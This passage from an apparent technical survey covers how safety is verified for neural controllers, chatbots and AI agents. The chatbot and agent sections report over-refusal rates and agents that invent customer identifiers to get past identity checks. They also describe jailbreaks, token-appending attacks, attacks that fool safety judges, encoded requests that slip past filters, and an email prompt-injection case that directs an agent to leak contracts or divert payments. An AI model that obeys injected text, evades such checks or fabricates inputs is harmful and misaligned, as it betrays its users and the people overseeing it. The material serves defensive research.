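Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but their own gesture results fit this poorly. The best standard network classified 94.1% of new images correctly but kept only 0.8% accuracy under attack. The largest network, trained with a newer form of adversarial training, reached 88.9% on new images and 89.7% on attacked images from the validation set. About five percentage points of accuracy is a small loss for that much robustness, though it may still be too much if attacks are rare. Results across the three tasks support measuring the loss for each system more than they support a general rule.

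### What tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools, has a category for neural networks in closed loops, a counterpart to VNN-COMP's tests of single networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks, which comprise 23 separate problems:

| Tool | Problems reported | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
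|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The results for immrax are not fully comparable because it assumes the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Its results table also lists a violation on one benchmark that the accompanying text describes as verified.

Together, the tools fully settled 21 of the 23 problems. For a car following another that suddenly brakes, four tools proved that it keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, each in about 3 seconds or less of computing. Another proof covers 5 seconds of flight by a small drone with 12 state variables. It took CORA 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

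A verification result can depend on how people are assumed to respond to the controller. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has some choice in how hard to accelerate. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle option, but found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the option that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

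Accumulated overestimates make the two remaining problems hard to verify. One controller balances a pole on a cart and makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions. CORA could prove that this controller meets its requirement only when the starting region was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. The other controller steers a spacecraft towards a docking point under a speed limit that depends on the distance to that point. Simulations suggest that it behaves correctly, but no tool has proved this for the full starting region.

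How a controller is trained can make its closed loop much easier to verify. One benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one with standard training and one trained on sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. But a controller described as robust can still violate its safety specification. Of two controllers for a double pendulum, the "more robust" one violated its specification, while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach proved that the "less robust" one met its own. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the more robust controller had to stay within tighter limits.

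These networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas some networks in VNN-COMP have millions of parameters. The benchmarks also give each controller the exact state, so they test safety without sensor errors or attacks on the sensors. Adding an attacker takes only one extra step in the calculation, but it enlarges the set at every decision, and long runs are already difficult without an attacker.

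### Controllers that steer by camera

All 12 benchmarks describe the situation in a few numbers, such as speeds and angles. If a controller uses a camera, the loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, f(P(xₖ))),

where P is the camera, which turns the true state into an image. A verifier can't pass a set of states through a real camera, so *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces P with a surrogate, a trained image generator like those used in specifications for perception networks. The generated image need not match the real one pixel by pixel. It only has to make the controller choose nearly the same action, so the surrogate can ignore details such as the texture of the sky if the controller does too.

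The same state can produce many images, for example in different light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) represents this variation with extra inputs to the surrogate camera. The procedure divides the starting states into cells and first simulates many samples for each cell to look for a failure. It then calculates bounds on all the images the surrogate could produce, the actions the controller could take and the states that could follow. It refines cells where necessary and also works backwards, so it combines the forward and backward methods.

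These proofs apply to the loop with the surrogate camera. Extending them to the real vehicle requires bounding how much the controller's action could differ between the real camera and the surrogate in any state, and enlarging the set of commands by that amount. A good average match isn't enough. In the wall example, a robot 1.5 metres from the wall should not move. If the real camera image makes it roll forward 10 centimetres where the surrogate predicts no movement, the robot breaks the requirement even though the proof about the surrogate is correct.

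## Language models: safety policies under hostile prompts

The specification for a chatbot is usually a written policy instead of a formula. It may, for example, forbid instructions for making explosives but allow a general explanation of why they explode. An attacker can send any text, so the perturbation set has no size limit. Because nobody can list all the permitted answers, a person or another model has to judge whether each response breaks the policy.

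A language model also picks its words at random, so the requirement becomes a bound on a probability:

for every text x: P( J(x, M(x)) = 1 ) ≤ δ.

M(x) is the model's response to x, J is a judge that returns 1 if the response breaks the policy, and δ is the failure rate the deployer accepts.

Anyone who calls a language model safe is claiming that its safety policy forbids the right things, that the model follows the policy on ordinary prompts, and that it also does so on hostile ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the policy to a law and the model to the court that applies it. A model can follow a bad policy faithfully, just as a court can apply a bad law. The paper lists four requirements: the model must tell instructions apart from other text in its input, a policy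 must exist, the model must know the policy, and the model must apply it to cases unlike those in its training.

### A policy written as eight rules

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, wrote a policy that a computer can partly check. A language model first answers fixed questions about a request, such as what its topic is and whether it asks for steps to follow, and about the response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight rules then turn these answers into a verdict. Six of them fit in a table:

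| Request | Verdict on a refusal | Verdict on a substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful |
| Sensitive topic, asks how to do something | Justified refusal | Harmful |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, doesn't ask how to do anything | Unjustified refusal | Helpful |

A solver proved that two rules with different verdicts never apply to the same case. This shows that the policy is consistent, but it can still give wrong verdicts. Suppose someone asks how to take a dangerous drug, and the chatbot explains the risks and how to get treatment. If the language model labels this as a substantive answer, the rules classify it as harmful, because they don't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative.

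The verdicts also depend on the language model's answers, which were unusable for eight of 200 test prompts. All eight were self-harm prompts that human raters had marked as harmful. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) also distinguishes between checking that an output meets a stated specification and checking that it is correct about the world, and its certificates do only the first.

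Lyu and Rahmani trained a chatbot with 465 pairs of responses ranked by these rules. It refused 85% of 655 toxic requests, but also 41% of 1,319 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, a failure called over-refusal. A chatbot that refuses everything never breaks a policy that only forbids harmful answers, so a refusal rate on hostile prompts means little without the rate on harmless ones.

### Judges that fail on attacked outputs

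Every measured rate of violations depends on the judge that decides which outputs count as violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested four automated judges on the outputs of attacked models. The researchers used five attack methods and 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Another automated judge, StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and labels of 3 or above counted as harmful.

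People considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the share that was harmless, but its counts and the distribution of scores indicate that this was the harmful share.) The researchers then balanced the sample so that guessing would be right half the time. The four judges did slightly better, averaging 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). A different threshold would not have made them reliable. Given one harmful and one harmless output from Llama 3.1, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

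Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining judge was right only 17% of the time.

The coin-flip result applies to doubtful cases, because the screening removed the clear refusals that any judge would recognise. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 950 clear refusals and 50 doubtful outputs, and a judge classifies all the refusals and half of the doubtful outputs correctly. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but every successful attack it reports comes from the 50 outputs on which it does no better than chance.

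This probably explains much of the contrast with *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which tested judges on 596 human-labelled outputs from HarmBench's own validation set. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful outputs, and people agreed with 84% of its flags. Three general chat models prompted as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. If a judge catches only 6% of violations and raises no false alarms, a measured violation rate of 1% means a true rate of about 17%.

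When a judge misses violations, the model looks safer than it is, and an attacker can cause these misses deliberately. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes to harmful outputs raised the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points, though the outputs remained just as harmful. It also reports that attacks aimed at the judge led it to classify every output as safe.

False alarms from the judge make an attack look stronger than it is, especially an attack that makes many attempts. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would almost certainly report a success. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags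 that people confirmed. That correction is rough, because one real violation among many false alarms is enough to break a policy. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before concluding that the attack worked.

The labellers counted a model's attempt to comply as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, so the study measures whether the model refused rather than whether its output would help anyone do harm.

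### Erase-and-check

One way to get a guarantee is to filter the prompts before the model answers them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. An attacker can fool it by adding tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, defends against up to d tokens added at the end:

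1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker appends 12 tokens to it. Deleting the last 12 tokens leaves P, which the filter flags, whatever the attacker appended. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's internals, so it works for a network of any size.

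The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For up to 20 tokens at the end, there are 21: the whole prompt and 20 shortened versions. If the attacker may insert one block of up to three tokens anywhere, and the received text has 30 tokens, the procedure has to remove every possible block. There are 30 + 29 + 28 of these, which makes 88 checks with the whole prompt. If the three tokens may be scattered, the procedure has to remove every combination of up to three tokens:

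1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 checks.

For six scattered tokens, the count is 768,212.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was the general model Llama 2, prompted to classify text, and the other was DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged, with or without added tokens | Harmless prompts passed, with up to 20 tokens erased from the end |
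|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | At least 92% of 520 | 97% of 520 |
| DistilBERT | 100% of 120 | 98% of 120 |

When the DistilBERT filter ran without erasing anything, and so without the guarantee, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero.

The percentages are averages over a list of requests, but an attacker can choose a request from the 8% that Llama 2 misses. Even with no misses among 120 prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.5%, by the same calculation as for random tests without a failure.

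More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each shortened version of a harmless prompt, independently of the others, 21 checks would raise a false alarm for 2% of harmless prompts and 4,526 checks for 99%. A real filter's errors are not independent, and shortening a harmless prompt can make it look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but looks harmful without its last words. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. It still passed 99% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to six scattered tokens, but each prompt took 28 seconds to check.

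Even a 2% false-alarm rate matters when most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the procedure refuses about 20,000 harmless requests in every million to stop at most 1,000 harmful ones. The rate could be higher in practice because ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, whereas Lyu and Rahmani used harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones.

Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample doesn't have to include the exact original prompt, because removing only part of the added text can be enough for the filter to detect the harmful request.

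The guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing. If the attacker words the same request differently, deleting words can't recover the wording that the filter flagged. This is true even if the attacker replaces only one word, since deleting the new word doesn't restore the old one. The filter may still recognise the reworded request, but there is no proof that it will.

A proof about rewording needs a list of rewordings or a measure of how far apart two meanings are. Koomullil's certificates cover only a finite set of rewordings declared in advance. They rely on the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts. The method is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it. In Koomullil's tests, this held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short hostile queries. Images pose a similar difficulty,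 because no simple measure of the distance between them matches human judgement.

### Bounds over a stated distribution of prompts

A tester who can't check every prompt can define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random and bound the average failure rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. The tester describes a network of connected items, such as questions or objects on a road, and the program picks items at random and turns them into prompts. The tester then uses the results to calculate a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, for the true failure rate.

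Lumos generalises several earlier certifiers. For one, Wang and colleagues linked harmful questions that are similar in meaning, created conversations by following random paths along the links, and bounded the probability that a conversation contains at least one harmful response. Another puts a random mixture of known jailbreak instructions before two requests that differ only in a person's gender, and a judge decides whether the responses show bias.

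Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images. A driving simulator produced 200 scenes for each condition. It also supplied the right answers, so a simple text comparison could serve as the judge. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
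| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the car stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The 3–10% result, which they describe as a critical safety risk, is closer to over-refusal, because the right turn was always possible in these scenes and the model's wrong answers ruled out a safe manoeuvre. Llava's failures on the stopping question are more worrying, because at least one of its answers was that the road was clear when a barrier stood ahead. But the interval doesn't separate such errors from unnecessary stops, so it isn't a bound on the probability of a crash.

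*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling also can't distinguish a rare violation from an impossible one if no harmful response turns up, because the interval's lower end is then zero. *BEAVER* (2025) instead uses the model's own word probabilities to calculate bounds for one prompt. It needs a safety property in Lamport's sense, which is a requirement that a partial response can break irreversibly, such as never revealing a private email address.

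Refusals are hard for BEAVER to certify because a model can word them in many ways, each too unlikely for the calculation to count. In two tests where a model's reasoning pointed to a refusal, BEAVER certified 45 of 103 answers as safe in one and 1 of 301 in the other.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two approaches. They drew 50 prompts from each of ten distributions that mix jailbreak instructions with a request for someone's email address, and ran BEAVER on each. On average, the model Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private information. When they sampled a single response to each prompt, the interval for this chance was 1% to 6%. They attribute the difference to the settings that control how the model picks its words. The sampled responses reflect the default settings, while BEAVER's bounds cover everything the model could generate. A certificate based on samples may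 therefore no longer hold if a deployer changes those settings.

The tester must also settle every choice before drawing the final sample. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers the case where a developer tries N sets of instructions for a judge and keeps the best. One set may look good by luck, so the method divides the allowed chance of error among all N. With no missed attacks in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3% if the developer tried one set, but 0.76% for the best of 100. The method assesses harmless inputs separately.

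A guarantee weakens further over a conversation of many turns. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the chance that 20 turns are all safe is at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes a method meant to give a tighter bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation and finding the worst path between the groups.

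None of these averages limits how often an attacker who chooses the prompt can succeed, just as the road-sign camera's average error rate didn't limit how often an attacker who chose the signs could fool it. Including known jailbreaks in the distribution accounts for attackers who pick among them at random, but not for one who uses the most effective one or invents a new one.

### Domain certification

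Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a bound that holds for every prompt, though only for one forbidden response at a time. They consider a chatbot that must keep to a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. They pair the main model with a guide, a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide doesn't receive the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it through the prompt alone.

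The system works as follows:

1. The main model writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The system compares the probability L(y | x) that the main model gave this response with the probability G(y) that the guide gives it.
3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k sets the strictness, the system returns the response.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

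For every prompt x, this gives

P(the system returns y) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The bound holds because the system returns y on a given attempt only if the main model generates y and the test accepts it. The test accepts y only when L(y | x), the main model's probability of generating y given x, is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the probability of returning y on one attempt is also at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts, the probability is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

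If the guide gives each token of a ten-token forbidden response a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with k = 5 and T = 1 the bound is (32/1,000)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. This bound holds for any prompt the attacker uses.

But the same forbidden content can have an enormous number of wordings. With 32 possible tokens at each of the ten positions, the bounds for all the combinations would add up to more than 1 and guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all forbidden responses, so they check the bound on a finite set of examples. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second needs a bound of about one in a billion to limit a given forbidden response to roughly one occurrence a year. That bound applies to each response separately, so the total for 1,000 forbidden responses could be 1,000 times higher.

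In a medical test, a bound of 1 in 100,000 for each off-topic example caused the system to reject 15% of acceptable medical answers. The share of medical benchmark questions that the main model answered correctly and the system let through fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. Tightening the bound to 1 in 10 billion reduced that share to 47.7%. Allowing more attempts per prompt recovers some rejected answers and loosens the bound only in proportion to the number of attempts.

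Staying on topic is also a different specification from being safe. A wrong drug dose is on topic for a medical chatbot. Emde and colleagues warn that the guide may not distinguish between sentences that look similar but have opposite meanings. They describe the method as "*shushing*" a model rather than aligning it. It suits harms outside the domain, such as a health chatbot helping with tax fraud.

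| | Erase-and-check | Lumos | Domain certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Share of listed harmful requests that get past the filter | Average failure rate over a distribution of prompts | Chance of each listed forbidden response |
| What it assumes | The attacker only adds tokens, up to d of them | Independent draws from the stated distribution, and a reliable judge | The listed responses represent the forbidden ones |
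| Does it cover an attacker? | Yes, for added tokens but not for rewording | Only one who picks prompts at random from the distribution | Yes, for any prompt |
| Harmless requests or answers refused | 2% to 3% for up to 20 appended tokens | None, because it measures a model without changing it | 15% at a bound of 1 in 100,000 |

### Giving the model more time to think

A developer can also try to make the model itself better at following its policy. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the deployer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested whether writing more helps two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, withstand attacks. They did not train the models against the attacks.

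The clearest results come from tasks with unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. For a fixed amount of hostile text, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though in some cases it rose first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Longer reasoning also made the models better at resisting hostile instructions on web pages.

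Real policies were harder to enforce. On about 60 forbidden requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks, longer thinking improved the results almost steadily. But when an attacking model could reword each request, learn from its failures and try up to 25 times, longer thinking made little difference, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the policies. The attacker typically removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a neutral question whose answer could serve good or bad purposes. The model assessed only this neutral question, which it was allowed to answer, while the automated judge compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a violation. In the notation for safety specifications, the model applied S(x′) and the judge applied S(x). In another test, the judge flagged a response about how people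 had plagiarised academic work in the past, although the researchers found nothing illicit in it.

This judge also came from StrongREJECT, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* later found that people confirmed only 22% of the flags raised by a version of it. That figure doesn't apply directly here because the study used other models and attacks, but it supports the explanation that the judge was at fault as well as the model.

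Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was set to think. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each of five settings and then tried the successful prompts from the other settings:

| Thinking time | Average attempts per successful attack | Share of 80 prompts from other settings that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11.0 | 36% |
| Second | 16.8 | 30% |
| Third | 15.6 | 21% |
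| Fourth | 15.9 | 20% |
| Highest | 22.6 | 19% |

The highest setting doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. Each setting had only 20 successes, so the small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

Longer thinking uses more computing time but generally improves ordinary performance, which adversarial training often reduces. A deployer still needs to measure over-refusal at the same thinking time.

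An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and fail more often, though a monitor can detect unusually short reasoning. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. In those long cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

### What no filter can do

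Some limits on filtering apply no matter how well the filter is built, but they depend on assumptions about what it can access and compute.

A filter that sees only a prompt can't tell apart two people who send the same words. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask for the lethal dose of a drug. If the policy allows an answer to the nurse and forbids it to the poisoner, any such filter will get one of them wrong. This limit disappears if the deployer knows who is asking or changes the policy to treat both alike.

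Filtering only the responses has the same weakness. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about how often to shower. Their guide receives only the answer, so it has to treat both cases the same way. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

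A filter that checks each request separately can also miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless questions. Checking the whole conversation helps, unless the person spreads the questions over several accounts.

The last limit comes from cryptography and assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker could then encode a harmful request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to solve, the filter can't distinguish the encoded request from an encoded harmless message, so it must block both or let both through. The argument doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, or to a model that refuses to decode such messages.

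A deployer can also block everything that the filter doesn't recognise. Domain certification does this for responses. A guide trained on medical text gives an encoded answer a tiny probability, so the system rejects it without decoding it. The system also rejects good medical answers if the guide gives their wording a tiny probability.

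## AI agents: constraints on actions rather than on text

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Each request consists of a tool's name and a few values, such as an account number and an amount, so a program can check these against a limit, a list of forbidden recipients or a record of approvals before the action is carried out. A program can check whether a payment exceeds 500 euros with one comparison, but deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon requires a judge, who may be wrong.

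Agents also seem to need such checks more than chatbots do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% for the content they produced but 30.4% for their behaviour.

### An email agent reads a hostile message

Suppose the manager of a small company asks an agent to read the morning's mail, answer routine questions and pay the invoices that are due. An attacker sends a message that asks about opening hours and then tells the agent to forward the latest customer contracts to an outside address. The model receives the manager's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from data. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it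 also threatens real products. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

The company now puts a checker between the model and the tools, with the rule that mail may go only to addresses in the company's address book:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending a text to a recipient.
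2. The checker looks up the recipient in the address book.
3. If the address is there, the checker passes the action to the mail server. Otherwise it returns an error to the model.

In the notation for safety specifications, the requirement is

for every text h and every action a that the model proposes after reading h: the system runs a only if a ∈ S(s),

where s is the checker's own record, such as the address book and the payments made so far. The model doesn't appear in the condition, so the perturbation set can contain every possible text. Even if the attack succeeds completely and the model tries to send the contracts, they don't reach the outside address by email. The system is robustly safe with respect to this rule although the model inside it isn't robust at all.

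The rule does not prevent other harms. The attacker's message could ask the agent to send the salary list to everyone in the address book. It could also claim that a regular supplier has a new bank account. If the agent repeats this claim in its summary and the manager changes the account number herself, the next payment goes to the attacker, even though the agent only wrote text and broke no rule about actions.

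### What the guarantee assumes

Every action has to pass through the checker. If the agent can also run code, that code may be able to send the contracts by another route. Loading a picture from an address that contains the stolen text also sends data out, without an email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that looks for such gaps before deployment. It treats an agent's workflow as a graph and checks, for example, whether any path skips a required human approval. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy of this kind. The check takes under a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. However, an agent that plans as it goes has no fixed graph to check.

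The checker's inputs must be trustworthy. If the agent can edit the address book, the hostile message can include an instruction to add the attacker's address first. Human approval has the same weakness. A manager who reads the model's description, "monthly rent", may approve a payment to the wrong account, so the approval window should show the account number and amount that the software will use. Dantas and colleagues compared the safety domains that seven checking systems cover. Six didn't address whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine, and the seventh did so only partly.

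The rules also have to cover sequences. With a limit of 500 euros per payment, an agent can make twenty payments of 499 euros and spend 9,980. The checker can prevent this by keeping a running total T for the day and allowing a payment p only if

T + p ≤ 1,000.

T starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above 1,000, so the daily limit holds after any number of actions. This is the same argument as a barrier function for a controller, with B = T − 1,000. The checker must add each payment to T when approving it. Otherwise, two payments of 300 euros that arrive together when T is 600 would both pass, for a total of 1,200.

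### Tracking where data came from

The salary list is harder to protect with a running total. The agent may read the list and may write to colleagues in sales, but it must not send them what it read. Information-flow tracking handles this by attaching labels to data. The salary list gets the label "payroll only", and anything from an outside sender gets the label "untrusted". Anything the system computes from several pieces of data inherits all their labels. The checker then applies two rules: payroll data may go only to payroll staff, and untrusted data may not determine a recipient or an amount.

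Once the agent has opened the salary list and the hostile message, everything the model writes carries the labels of both. If it proposes an email to a colleague in sales, the checker blocks it. Rewording or encoding the list could get it past a text filter but not past this checker, because the labels depend on what the model has read rather than on the wording of its output.

However, the same rules stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice, because the amount arrived by email and is therefore untrusted. Splitting the work between two models reduces this loss of usefulness. One writes a plan from the manager's request alone, and the other, which has no tools, reads the mail and fills in values such as the invoice amount. A hostile message then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still falsify a value, so either the manager has to approve such values or the checker has to compare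 them with a purchase order. An agent built this way can't carry out a request like "do whatever the client asks for in her email", because the plan would depend on untrusted text. The false claim about the supplier's bank account can also still reach the manager in a summary.

### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single checker is enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Their example is a care robot whose language model plans visits to three rooms. Before the robot starts, a user layer can check whether the plan follows the caregiver's request and the home's policies, such as rest hours. An operational layer can find that one room is closed for a clinical procedure only after observing the building. A functional layer then controls the robot's movements as they happen.

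Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability if the assumption is true. The guarantee of one layer provides the assumption of the next. If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, the chain rule gives

P(all three hold) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O).

If each of the three factors is 0.99, the result is about 97%. If testers know only how often each layer fails on its own, they can add the failure rates to show that the overall probability is at least 1 − 0.03, or 97%. For a robot that carries out 20 plans a day, that bound allows one unsafe plan about every two days. If each layer failed once in 10,000 plans, the bound would allow one about every five and a half months.

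This design has no measured results, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities from realistic runs as an open problem. They focus on safety rather than security, and failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to failure rates under attack. Their claim that three layers are the minimum also fits robots better than office software. An email agent has no physical movement to control, so it would have little use for the functional layer.

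### Safer actions and unfinished tasks

Rule checkers have been measured the most. According to Dantas and colleagues, the rule language AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and evaluating a rule took milliseconds. In a simulated file system, Koomullil tested a checker that verifies one condition before each action and another after it. It blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden text patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The proofs were valid, but the rules were incomplete, so a third of the unsafe actions violated none of them. The log showed which conditions were missing. Adding them would stop those actions but would not ensure that the checker blocks others.

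An agent's usefulness depends heavily on what happens after an action is blocked. Agent-C, another system in the review, enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its request, so the model produces a permitted action instead of an error. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Plain blocking did much worse in a study by Sah and colleagues. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential single-study finding in their review. The study used simulated customer-service tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly without breaking a rule. The checker blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. Agents that could not get past an identity check made up customer identifiers and tried again, often until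 they were stuck in a loop. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe action will get past an imperfect checker. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions during a task and the checker has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, at least one gets through 46% of the time.

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, on one benchmark. The models may have failed some of the tasks anyway. No one has replicated the exact figures, although Dantas and colleagues mention another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety constraint.

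| | Rule checking | Information-flow tracking | Probabilistic designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | No action that a rule forbids takes place | Labelled data never reaches a forbidden recipient | A lower bound on the chance that a plan is safe |
| What it depends on | Complete rules, genuine identifiers | Correct labels on every source | Failure rates that still apply in use |
| The salary list goes to a colleague in sales | Possible, unless a rule covers this sequence | Blocked | Possible, at an estimated rate |
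| Measured safety | 67% of injected unsafe actions blocked (Koomullil); full compliance with ordering rules (Agent-C) | Not among the nine main claims that Dantas and colleagues graded | 65% less unsafe behaviour by household agents with ProbGuard, a monitor that predicts violations; nothing yet for the three-layer design |
| Usefulness | From 4.5 points more tasks completed (Agent-C) to under 5% completed safely (Sah and colleagues) | Loses tasks that must follow instructions from outside | 80.4% of household tasks completed with ProbGuard |

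### Translating policies into formal rules

All these designs need someone to turn a policy written in English into rules a program can check. Dantas and colleagues rank this translation among the most important open problems, mainly because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct on a benchmark called Planetarium.

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. A single reviewer selected the studies. In September, three of them screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well with one another. However, the repeated search returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten suitable ones that the first search had missed. They then graded the evidence for nine main claims on a scale borrowed from medicine. Seven claims, including the one about translation, received the lowest grade, which means that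 further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Later figures for translation already differ. The original benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), gave language models descriptions of simple puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and required them to write the starting position and the goal in PDDL, a language that planning software can read. For GPT-4o, 96.1% of the outputs were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable puzzle, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. The 34.2% figure came from a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. Many errors were formal, with the models repeatedly adding object types that these puzzles don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored such errors.

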